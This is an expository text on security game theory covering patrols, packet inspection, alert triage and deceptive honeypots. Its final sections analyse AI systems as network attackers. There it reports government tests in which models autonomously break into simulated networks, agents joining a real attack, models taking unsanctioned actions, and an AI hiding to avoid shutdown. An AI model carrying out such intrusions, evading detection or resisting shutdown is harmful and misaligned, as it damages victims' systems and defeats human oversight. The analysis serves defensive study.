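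In their basic model, each defender has one target, all targets are equally valuable, and the cost of coverage is proportional to the amount. The attacker sees how well each target is guarded and strikes the least guarded one, choosing at random if there is a tie. Suppose there are two defenders, each would lose 10 if an attack on her target succeeded, and guarding a target all the time costs 9.

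If neither defender buys any coverage, the attacker picks one of them at random, and each expects to lose 5. But if the first buys 1 percent coverage for 0.09, the attacker will certainly choose the second, who now expects to lose 10. The second defender's best reply is to buy 2 percent, which sends the attack back to the first. They keep outbidding each other until both guard their targets all the time. Neither then wants to cut back, because a defender who stopped guarding would save 9 and lose 10.

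| | First defender's loss | Second defender's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither guards | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the first guards, at 1 percent | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 |
| Both guard all the time | 9 | 9 | 18 |

A single owner of both targets would leave them unguarded and accept the loss of 10, but the two separate defenders together spend 18 to prevent it. Ten defenders would together spend 90 to prevent the same loss. If the two defenders agreed to share the loss wherever the attack fell, each would expect to lose 5, and neither would gain by pushing the attack onto the other.

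If guarding a target costs more than the target is worth, there is no equilibrium. At a cost of 12, the defenders keep raising their coverage above each other's until one of them would rather give up and lose 10. The other can then cut her coverage to almost nothing, and the defenders start raising their coverage again.

The waste doesn't always grow with the number of defenders. Lou and colleagues show that if each target's owner loses something even when nobody attacks it, the ratio of the defenders' total loss to the lowest possible total levels off. The model also assumes that one attack will come whatever the defenders do. If guards at every target made the attacker give up for good, some of the spending that looks wasteful in the model would be worthwhile.

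### When failures spread

A defender can also protect too little if part of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a power plant supplies five water pumps that belong to another company. If an attack on the plant succeeds, its owner loses 6 and all five pumps stop, so the water company loses 10. If a single pump is attacked, the water company loses 2. The attacker gains whatever the two companies lose, so he strikes the plant and gains 16.

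Guarding the plant all the time would cost its owner 8. Guarding it 90 percent of the time would cost 7.2 and send the attacker to a pump, because the plant would then be worth only 1.6 to him. Together, the two companies would lose 9.2 instead of 16. But the plant's owner would pay 7.2 to avoid a loss of 6, so she leaves it unguarded. If the water company paid her 3 towards the guards, both would be better off.

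Lou and colleagues simulated both effects together on artificial networks of 64 targets, divided among 1 to 64 defenders. A successful attack could spread from each target to its neighbours with a given probability. When attacks rarely spread, more defenders led to too much protection, and the results were worst when each defender had one target.

When failures spread easily, the defenders protected too little. The problem was worst with a moderate number of defenders, while 64 defenders came close to the best possible result. With a few defenders, the targets that most needed protection often lay on the borders between them, and no defender found it worthwhile to protect these targets when the benefit went mostly to the others. A defender with only one target is more willing to protect it because she doesn't have to worry about sending the attacker to another of her own.

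Lou and colleagues used a computer search to find approximate equilibria in games with one attack on three sections of real power grids. For most ways of dividing up the grid, the results were close to the best possible. Overprotection was the main problem, and only when there were many defenders. Because the equilibria are approximate and the games had only one attack, the results are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

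### Defenders who share the same targets

Several agencies may also patrol the same place. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) gives the example of the U.S. Coast Guard and local police departments, which patrol independently in some major American ports. In its model, any defender can guard any target, and the defenders may disagree about which targets matter most.

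Defenders who don't coordinate do worse partly because they duplicate each other's patrols. If two agencies each guard a pier half the time and randomize their schedules independently, both are there a quarter of the time and both are absent another quarter. The pier is guarded 75 percent of the time, but it would be guarded 100 percent of the time if they took turns.

When two defenders value targets differently and so prefer different ones to be attacked, the attacker can't break a tie between those targets in favour of both. Lou and colleagues point out that each defender could leave her own target unguarded, believing that the attacker will favour her by striking the other's. Gan and colleagues therefore have every defender assume that the attacker will choose the tied target that is worst for that defender.

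Under this rule, an exact equilibrium may not exist, just as a single defender may have no weak equilibrium. Deciding whether an exact equilibrium exists is NP-hard. But if every defender wants every target to be safe, then for any positive amount, however small, there are plans from which no defender can gain more than that amount by deviating. Gan and colleagues can also efficiently compute the limit of these plans as the amount shrinks to zero.

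Schedules can prevent defenders from reaching a stable arrangement. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (Song, Ling and Fang, 2023) studies patrols that cover several targets at once and can only redirect an attack, not stop it. In its example, four neighbourhoods form a two-by-two grid. One agency's patrols run mainly along the rows and the other's mainly along the columns. The first agency would rather see an attack on one diagonal of the grid, and the second on the other. Wherever the attack is heading, one of the agencies can move its patrols and push it to a neighbourhood it minds less. The other agency then does the same, so the two never settle.

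The cycle disappears if a patrol may skip places on its route. Song and colleagues prove that an equilibrium then always exists for two defenders and can be computed in polynomial time. With more than two defenders, their method needs further assumptions about the schedules. They also report that in later work by Gan and co-authors, where defenders have no schedules, an equilibrium always exists whether or not the defenders coordinate.

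As with the air marshals, this freedom is hard to grant in practice, because a police force would have to send officers through a neighbourhood with instructions not to protect it.

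## Security games for computer networks

Like the airport police, a company's security staff are short of resources. They have more machines, messages and warnings than they can check, and an intruder can scan the network before choosing where to break in. By 2012 researchers were adapting the patrol model to this problem. In the adapted model, the target is a computer or the path that data take to reach it, and the patrol unit is an inspection of traffic, an hour of an analyst's time or a decoy machine. In the USC group's review of the field, Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) survey the early attempts and admit that researchers choose a game for a given network problem mainly by intuition, with little data to check the choice.

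### Inspecting some of the traffic

Networks send data in small units called packets. A security system can inspect a packet's contents, but this slows the network, so it can inspect only some of the traffic. *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (Vaněk, Yin and colleagues, 2012) treats the acceptable delay as the defender's budget. The defender chooses what fraction of packets to inspect at random at each inspection point, such as a firewall. The attacker knows these fractions when he chooses which targets to attack with the machines he controls. A malicious packet routed through two points that each inspect half the traffic has a one-in-four chance of getting through.

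In one published example, the attacker controls two machines and can reach two targets, worth 2 and 6. Three inspection points carry 5, 3 and 5 units of traffic, and the defender can inspect 6 units in total. Packets for the more valuable target pass the second point, and packets for the other target pass the first and third. The solution inspects none of the traffic at the first point, 86 percent at the second and 69 percent at the third. The attacker then sends one packet towards the more valuable target. It gets through 14 percent of the time, so the defender loses 0.86 on average.

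The attacker also incurs a penalty of 1 if the defender detects the packet, because she can then block the machine that sent it. This leaves him an expected gain of only 0.001. Moving a little inspection from the third point to the second would make both targets unprofitable and deter him. Vaněk and colleagues, however, report that he stays away only when the penalty is above 1.2, perhaps because their software sometimes returned a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall.

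An attacker can also send packets to one target from several machines at once, and the defender has to catch them all. If two packets take a route where she inspects 69 percent of the traffic, she catches both only 47 percent of the time.

Vaněk and colleagues tested the method only on simulated networks. They could solve the full game for at most three attacking machines and three targets, but an approximate method handled a network of 2,000 nodes in about 50 hours. The model assumes that inspection always recognizes a malicious packet, so the results measure only how well the defender spreads her inspections.

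### Choosing which alerts to investigate

Intrusion detection software raises alerts about suspicious activity, and most are false alarms. When criminals broke into the retailer Target in 2013, the software raised alerts, but staff missed them among all the others. In 2017, Schlenker, Xu and colleagues modelled this problem in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, with advice from U.S. Air Force experts. The Air Force's systems generate millions of alerts a day, and thousands remain after automatic screening.

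If analysts always investigate the most serious alerts on the most important systems first, an attacker who learns this can work undisturbed on less important systems. Suppose a critical system and a minor one each produce 100 alerts a day, and analysts can investigate 100 in total. The attacker gains 10 from an undetected attack on the critical system, 4 from one on the minor system, and nothing if an analyst investigates the alert he causes.

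| Rule | Critical alerts investigated | Minor alerts investigated | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical system first | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Equal odds | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Best random mix | 71% | 29% | 2.86 |

The full model adds separate chances of a high, medium or low alert for each method of attack. In one example, an attempt to overload a system causes a high alert 80 percent of the time, a medium one 15 percent and a low one 5 percent. The model also lets analysts differ in how long they take over each type of alert and how well they recognize each method of attack. The defender chooses at random among the possible assignments of alerts to analysts.

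As with air marshals' tours, some average levels of coverage are impossible to schedule. An analyst who needs 0.4 of a shift for each alert could in theory handle 2.5 alerts per shift but can finish only two. This makes finding the best plan NP-hard even with one analyst, so Schlenker and colleagues developed a faster approximate method.

They tested it in simulation, on randomly generated games with 20 systems and ten analysts. With four types of alert, the planned assignments gave the defender an average payoff of −7.52, compared with −9.09 when analysts took the highest priorities first and −9.65 when they picked alerts at random. The planned assignments reduced the defender's average loss by about a sixth compared with the priority rule. But the defender lost at most 10 from any undetected attack in these games, so an average loss of 7.52 means that at least three quarters of the attacks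 went undetected even with the planned assignments. The simulated attacker also behaved exactly as assumed in the model, which favours the planned assignments, as it did in ARMOR's simulations.

The model takes the usual number of alerts as given, but an attacker may be able to raise it, unlike the number of terminals at an airport. If he triggers 100 extra false alarms on the critical system in the example, the same 71 investigations cover only 36 percent of its alerts, and his expected gain there rises from 2.86 to 6.4. Even if the defender notices and sends every analyst to the critical system, the attacker's expected gain is still 5.

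*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) also applies game theory to sorting alerts. It covers both outside attackers and insiders who misuse their access to data such as medical records.

### Decoys and disguises

A honeypot is a decoy computer that wastes attackers' time and lets the defender study their methods. In *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks*, Pibil, Lisy and colleagues (2012) ask how best to use such decoys. If ten real machines stand among ten decoys that look just like them, an attacker who picks one hits a decoy half the time. By comparison, guarding ten piers half the time would take five boats. Sinha and colleagues describe a later design that uses a map of the steps an intruder could take through the network, including each step's cost and chance of success. The defender chooses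 how many decoys of each type to add, and the attacker picks the best remaining route.

A defender can also disguise her real machines. In *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries*, Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) model a defender who chooses how each machine answers when an attacker scans it to learn what software it runs. The attacker can't tell apart machines that give the same answer, so he attacks a random machine from the group with the highest average value.

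In one example, three machines are worth 10, 0 and 6 to an attacker. The first can only look like type A and the third only like type B, but the worthless one can look like either. If it looks like type A, the type A machines are worth 5 on average, so the attacker chooses the type B machine and gains 6. If it looks like type B, he attacks the only type A machine and gains 10. The defender should therefore make the worthless machine look like type A, so that the attacker cannot tell it from the most valuable one.

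Disguising machines cannot reduce the attacker's expected gain below the average value of all the machines, 5.33 here, because at least one group must have an average at least that high. Adding decoys can lower the overall average. For example, adding a second worthless machine that looks like type B gives the two groups averages of 5 and 3, so the attacker expects to gain 5 instead of 6.

This design keeps the Stackelberg order of moves but has no patrol units or randomization. Schlenker and colleagues assume that administrators change a network too rarely to draw a new disguise each day, so the defender commits to one fixed arrangement. The attacker is uncertain because machines look alike, but only until he finds a way to tell them apart.

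Of the three designs, only the disguises have a reported test against people. In *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN*, Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues had 30 participants attack a virtual network. Four fifths of the participants had practical experience in cybersecurity. Half faced a version of the optimal disguises and half faced random ones. In each of five rounds, participants scanned 12 machines, then chose one machine and a tool to attack it with. They earned between 2 and 15 points if the tool matched the machine's true software.

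The optimal disguises were not statistically significantly better than random ones, either in how often attacks succeeded or in the points attackers earned. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also chose differently from the attacker in the model. In the first round with optimal disguises, most of them attacked a machine worth only 2 points because success was certain. A plan built for an attacker who maximizes his expected gain may waste effort on people who prefer a sure thing, a problem that quantal response was meant to address for patrols.

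The experiment was also unrealistic because it gave participants a table showing how many machines of each true type lay behind each disguise. This table should have helped the attackers, and a real intruder is unlikely to have one.

None of these articles reports its method being used in an organization's daily operations. In their 2020 review of twelve years of the group's projects, Perrault and colleagues mention cybersecurity only as a proposed use of a game designed for screening airport passengers. A company might use such methods without saying so, but there is no public record of their use on computer networks, as there is for LAX and Boston harbour.

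### Defences that can be copied

A boat that guards one pier leaves the others unguarded, so the defender has to ration the boat's time. But a software fix, once written, can protect every machine with the same flaw, and using it on one doesn't leave less for the others.

If the targets in the four-target example were computers with the same flaw, one fix could protect them all from attacks on that flaw, and the defender would have no reason to randomize or keep her plan secret. This difference greatly favours the defender if she finds the flaw first.

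The attacker can also reuse his work, because a method that breaks into one machine will usually break into others that run the same software. He could therefore take all four targets and gain 22. Releasing a fix can help him, because comparing the old and new versions of the software may show him where the flaw was.

Installing the fix also takes time. If 1,000 machines need it and the staff can update 50 a day, half are still exposed after ten days. If the attacker can strike all of them at once, the staff should update the most valuable machines first. If each break-in takes a lot of work and he can manage only one, he can use a predictable order to work out which machines will stay exposed longest, so it is worth making the order somewhat random.

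### Flaws that nobody has listed

Airport security staff know how many terminals they have to protect, but a network's defender may know all her machines without knowing all the ways into them. A security game can't assign coverage to a target that is missing from its list. If the four-target example had an unlisted fifth target worth 8, the defender would lose 8 however she divided the patrol among the other four.

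This mostly helps the attacker, who needs to find only one unknown flaw. The defender has some advantages in searching for flaws, such as access to her own source code and records, and she can fix a flaw everywhere it occurs once she finds it.

Inspections and alerts can avoid part of the problem because they rely on signs of an attack, not a list of flaws. This is one reason the alert model has no explicit list of targets. But the model assumes that the defender knows how likely each kind of attack is to cause each kind of alert. If a new kind of attack causes an alert only half the time, a defender who investigates every alert would still miss half of these attacks.

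Some researchers assume that prevention will fail. In FlipIt, a game that Sinha and colleagues describe, the attacker eventually takes over any system, and the defender has to spend effort on detecting this and recovering control. Sinha and colleagues point out that the game leaves out too much detail for a network's staff to use it to decide where to put their defences.

### Cheap attempts by unknown attackers

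An attacker who watches an airport for 100 days can estimate its coverage with a typical error of about five percentage points. On a network, he might send 10,000 test packets in an afternoon. If he can tell which ones the defender inspected, his typical error falls to about half a point. The assumption that the attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy is therefore more realistic for some networks than for airports.

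Network attackers are harder to stop when they lose nothing by failing, because they can keep trying, unlike a terrorist whom the police catch at a checkpoint. At an inspection point that stops 86 percent of malicious packets, an attacker who can try 15 times has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through.

Blocking the machine that sent a malicious packet would limit the attacker only if the defender could identify it. Vaněk and colleagues set the penalty for being caught to zero when the attacker fakes the sender's address. Complete deterrence then requires much more coverage. In the four-target example, two patrol units could deter an attacker who lost 5 when caught. If he loses nothing, any chance of success makes an attack worth trying, so the defender must guard all four targets all the time.

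Employees are an exception, because their employer knows who they are. Sinha and colleagues describe "audit games", in which an organization such as a hospital checks a sample of the times its staff looked at private records and chooses how severely to punish violations. Severe punishment deters more people, but it creates a hostile workplace and lowers productivity, so the best policy sets both the number of checks and the penalty.

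Repeated attempts also give the defender data, which airports lack. She can see what intruders look for and learn from how they probe a decoy. Disguising servers can also slow intruders down. If one of three servers has a flaw and all three look alike, an attacker may have to try his method on each, which gives her more chances to notice. But because she learns from what he does, he can also mislead her, as in the games where an attacker acts as if his payoffs were different.

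### Work that still has to be rationed

Copying doesn't remove every shortage. An analyst investigating one alert can't investigate another, and each packet inspection uses up part of a fixed allowance of delay. These limits have the same form as the limit on patrol boats, and an attacker who can predict how the defender allocates analysts and inspections can avoid them. The case for randomizing is strongest where new alerts and packets keep arriving, because yesterday's inspection doesn't protect against today's attack.

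Random scheduling only partly suits expert review of software. Suppose one team can review one of four systems each month. An attacker who knows the order can concentrate on the system that comes last, so a random order weighted by value makes sense at first. But the fixes from a review stay in place after the team moves on, unlike the protection from a dog team that has left the terminal. After four months the team has reviewed all four systems, and it needs to return only when the software changes or someone discovers a new kind of flaw. A defender who kept choosing systems at random, as with patrols, would sometimes repeat a recent review before every system had been reviewed once.

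## Scaling the approach to a society facing AI attackers

A government protecting a whole country with a security game would have far more targets than any airport, but the calculation would probably be the easy part. ORIGAMI mostly sorts the targets by value and works down the list, which an ordinary computer could do for ten million targets in minutes. Complicated tours or routes can still make the problem NP-hard, though an approximate answer may be good enough.

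The harder problem is what to put into the model, and more computing power does not solve it. The deployed systems relied on a list of targets and a rough estimate of each one's value to the attacker. They assumed that he would attack once, after slow surveillance, and that capture would hurt him. They also had a single defender who could commit to a plan.

Here, an AI attacker is an AI system that works out its own steps, whether a criminal directs it or it pursues its own goals. We largely have to infer how well each assumption holds against such an attacker, because the public tests measure whether AI systems can break into networks, not how they respond to patrols.

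### What AI systems can already attack

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports the length of the longest cyber task a model can complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the length by eight and the second by about 34. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

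These tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering, and only six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests no longer show where its limit is. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, which makes results comparable over time but means they understate what the newest models can do.

For longer tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, one of them requires a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. But the network was small, nobody was defending it, and the model started with access to it.

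AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months preparing it with help from a security firm and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security authority. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

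Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they finished. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the median times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
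| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main defences for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first.

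Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum. It also reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a well-written phishing email to a fully automated break-in, so these cases don't show that AI systems are carrying out such attacks alone.

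### Targets nobody listed and values nobody knows

Zero Energy shows how an attacker can find a way in that isn't on the defender's list. The network's builders tried to leave no route, and they had experts check the design. The faulty router makes the result weaker evidence of the models' skill, but the builders had overlooked it, and ordinary company networks have plenty of overlooked flaws.

Most attackers so far have used familiar routes. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* quotes an NCSC finding that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects more incidents because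 attackers can find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, not because AI has produced new methods.

A defender can therefore list the main kinds of route and decide where to start, but can't calculate coverage from that list, because a single public-facing application may contain many undiscovered flaws. The 88 percent also reflects what attackers did when other routes took more skill or effort. If organizations closed the four common routes, an AI attacker could switch to others more easily than a human team could.

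The attacker's values are even harder to estimate. In Boston, analysts could reason that terrorists want deaths, economic damage and publicity. An AI system with its own goals might value a data centre, for its computing power, more than a power station whose loss would do people far more harm. Like the attacker in the two-site example, it could also mislead a defender who tried to learn its goals from its behaviour.

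The zero-sum approach used for PROTECT deals with part of this problem, because it guarantees the defender a minimum expected payoff whatever the attacker wants. She still has to estimate her own losses, but a government knows more about the effects of losing a hospital or a water supply than about an AI system's goals. The assumption that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs may be the easiest to do without. However, the guarantee covers only the targets on her list, and she can't use it to work out how much coverage would deter the attacker, because that depends on what he stands to gain and lose.

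### Many attacks, much faster

The single-attack assumption is the least plausible one for software that can copy itself. In August 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face the month before. At the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, 700 runs like those on Zero Energy would cost about $118,000. In the earlier example with 10,000 targets and 100 patrol units, 693 of 700 simultaneous attacks would succeed on average.

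That calculation treats the targets as equally hard to attack and the attacks as independent. Copies of the same model may well try the same methods, so a defence that stops one could stop most of the others. Shared methods would help a defender who had found the right defence and hurt one who hadn't.

The Stackelberg model already assumes that the attacker knows the coverage of every target, so faster surveillance is a smaller problem than faster attacks. Ben Dewar-Powell, AISI's chief information security officer, says campaigns that used to take weeks can take hours when an attacker runs them in parallel, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*.

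Suppose staff inspect a network once a week at a random moment and recognize any attack in progress. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, has about a 9 percent chance of coinciding with an inspection. An attack that takes 5 hours and 18 minutes, like its fastest run, would lower the chance to 3 percent. To get back to 9 percent, the staff would have to inspect about three times as often. In the game, faster attacks reduce coverage even if the number of patrol units stays the same.

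Defenders also have less time to fix known flaws. The NCSC warned in 2025 that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks had fallen to days and could shrink to hours, as City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reports. After the Zero Energy results, Haigh advised organizations to fix flaws within hours. That would be hard for a hospital whose staff must test each update before installing it on equipment patients depend on.

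An AI attacker can also change its approach during an attack. On Zero Energy, the AI models formed hypotheses about the services that blocked them, designed experiments to test these hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The attacker in a patrol game, however, chooses one target and then succeeds or fails. Models of routes through a network fit an attacker who learns from each blocked step better, but they require the defender to know the routes.

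### What an AI attacker loses when caught

Patrols can prevent attacks even when there are too few of them to stop most attacks, provided that the attacker has enough to lose. Suppose a successful attack on a target gains him R, and capture leaves him L worse off than if he had not attacked. By the coverage formula worked out earlier, his expected payoff falls to zero at a coverage of R ÷ (R + L). To deter attacks on every target, the defender therefore needs total coverage of at least

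sum over all targets of R ÷ (R + L)

In the four-target example, the values of R are 10, 6, 4 and 2. The table shows how much coverage the defender needs, depending on how much the attacker loses when caught.

| Loss when caught | Coverage needed at targets 1 to 4 | Patrol units needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 4 |
| 1 | 91%, 86%, 80%, 67% | 3.23 |
| 5 | 67%, 55%, 44%, 29% | 1.94 |
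| 50 | 17%, 11%, 7%, 4% | 0.39 |

One patrol unit is enough once the loss reaches about 15. With 100 units and 10,000 equally valuable targets, each target has 1 percent coverage, so an attacker is deterred only if he would lose at least 99 times as much when caught as he would gain by succeeding.

At exactly the required coverage, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away. A small shortfall can lead him to attack, so a defender who relies on deterrence should provide more coverage than the formula requires.

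No one has published a measurement of L for an AI system, and there are two very different ways to think about it. The first is that stopping one copy costs the attacker almost nothing. If an attack would bring in $100,000 and a failed attempt wastes $168 of computing time, deterrence requires coverage of 99.8 percent. An AI system that could replace lost copies would similarly lose little when one was stopped. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI has seen models' ability to replicate themselves increase quickly.

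AISI's spring 2026 tests also effectively set the loss to zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute as saying that models faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. The tests therefore show what a model can do when it has no reason to be careful, but not whether it would act differently, or give up, if an alert could end the operation.

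The second possibility is that one detection exposes the system and leads its developer to shut down every copy. If the copies together could otherwise expect to gain 1,000, the loss when caught is 1,000, and the defender in the four-target example can deter all attacks with about 2 percent of one patrol unit's time. In that case, an AI attacker would be far easier to deter than a terrorist, because a terrorist group can survive the capture of one member.

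But this works only if someone notices the attack, recognizes that an AI system is behind it, traces it to the right model and can stop every copy. If that happens after only one capture in a hundred, and the attacker loses nothing from the others, the average loss per capture is 10, not 1,000. The defender then needs 1.33 patrol units. Better investigation could therefore deter attacks as much as many extra patrols would.

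A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. Haigh cites AISI as reporting that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expects them to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. The developer also couldn't switch off a stolen copy of a closed model. The prospect of a complete shutdown is therefore most credible for a closed model that nobody has stolen.

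Even a large shared loss deters less than the formula implies if the copies attack all at once, because the attacker suffers the loss only once. Suppose again that 10,000 targets each have 1 percent coverage, and that a single capture costs the attacker 500 times what one success gains him. One attack then has an expected payoff of about −4R, so he would not make it. But 700 simultaneous attacks would gain him 693R on average, leaving him about 193R ahead after an almost certain loss of 500R. The threat of shutdown could prevent small attacks while leaving a strong incentive for very large ones that finish before anyone can respond.

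Deterrence also assumes that the attacker weighs what it might lose. A model that single-mindedly pursues a task may not consider the risk of shutdown. One that does might hide better instead of staying away, and this would lower the defender's coverage. A person who directs an attack risks arrest, but may be harder to trace if the agent works for days without instructions.

Some harm is also too serious for capture to make up for it, and the loss from being caught deters only attackers who consider it beforehand. In August 2026, after AI models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, the NCSC warned that relying on detecting such incidents after the fact would not be enough.

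### Who commits, and who is watching

A Stackelberg game requires a defender who can choose a plan for all the targets and stick to it. In a whole society, thousands of companies and public bodies each protect their own systems, so they can divert attacks to one another or neglect flaws that mainly endanger others. The NCSC can advise a company to install an update, but the company's own staff have to do it.

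Britain is trying to centralize some of this work. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports that the government has announced £70 million for a centre to deal with vulnerabilities in real time and £60 million to start work on a National Cyber Shield. If these projects succeed, a single body could direct some of the country's inspections, much as the airport police direct the dog teams.

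A society using this approach would also have to make its commitment visible. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not really a leader. Anyone can see the patrol dogs at LAX, but attackers on a network may learn about a defence only when it blocks them, so a well-defended company might not deter anyone.

The threat to shut down a model is also weaker if hospitals and banks depend on that model. A government that had announced it would order every copy offline after one confirmed attack might hesitate when the time came, and an attacker who foresaw this would take the threat less seriously. Backup systems that let hospitals and banks manage without the model would make the threat more believable.

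The defender also has to allow for an attacker who adapts. In another example from the same paper, the leader's payoff is x × y. She chooses x, and the follower responds by lowering y by η × x. If y starts at 10 and η is 0.5, a leader who ignores this response will keep raising x, but one who anticipates it will stop at 10, where her payoff peaks at 50. A defender who relies more and more on a single filter may face a similar problem, because attackers gain more reason to find a way round it.

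The leader has to know η, which measures how strongly the follower adapts, to decide when to stop. A new model can change η suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its two successors solved it every time.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes Stackelberg games between language models. The leader sends a message, the follower decides what to do, and each reasons using a structured prompt. The paper applies this to spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. The follower in a classical game calculates the best response, whereas the model receiving the message produces a range of possible responses, with probabilities that depend on its prompt, private information and training data.

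*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) defines the equilibrium of such a game as a prompt for the leader and a rule that gives the follower's prompt for each message. This definition describes the attack more realistically than a table of payoffs, since a phishing message can work because of how it sounds. But it treats the models as black boxes, and a defender setting coverage needs to know how often a given model would choose each target.

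PROTECT's designers faced the same question about terrorists and had to guess λ, the parameter that measures how closely an attacker's choices follow the payoffs. Researchers should be able to measure λ for language models by running the experiment with the eight gates thousands of times on the system they are worried about. But the result might not apply to the next model, or even to the same model with a different prompt.

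### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them. In 2025, the U.S. defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest for automated systems that do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws planted by the organizers (77 percent) and fixed 43 of them, at about $152 per fix. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent.

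At that price, fixing 10,000 flaws would cost about $1.5 million, which is little for a government. But 27 of the 70 planted flaws went unfixed, and an attacker may need only one. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

Defenders have an advantage because they can usually read their own source code. In tests by the security firm XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could also read the source code. An attacker may have to work without the code, unless the software is open source.

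Finding flaws is useful only if someone deals with them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in October 2025 that the most under-appreciated threat was AI revealing far more weaknesses than organizations could sort and fix. He expects a "painful correction" for companies that can't use AI in their defence, but thinks the country will end up much better protected.

The NCSC envisages "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks as they happen. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive asks whether anyone will act on what the red agents find. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, another security company, supports the plan because human teams will struggle to keep up with automated attacks. He also warns that in hospitals and other critical places, a wrong defensive action can do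 as much damage as an attack. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but Ferguson's warning points to a harm that patrol games usually leave out. Unlike a dog team sent to the wrong terminal, a blue agent can do harm where it acts, for example by wrongly disconnecting a hospital's computers.

One of the optimists' arguments is that AI could add patrol units cheaply. If AI agents could investigate every alert competently, the defender would no longer need to choose which alerts to investigate. But an attacker can run more agents too, so it matters what happens when both sides add them.

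### What happens when both sides grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that growth on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D and fixes them. If neither finds more than N, the number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

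A × (N − D) ÷ N

In their other model, an army tries to break through a border. In their illustration, the army can attack at ten points and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. Each point has room for only a limited force, here one unit. The defender spreads her forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates his. The table shows the results of both models when the two sides invest equally.

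| Investment by each side | Zero-days, out of 10 flaws | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
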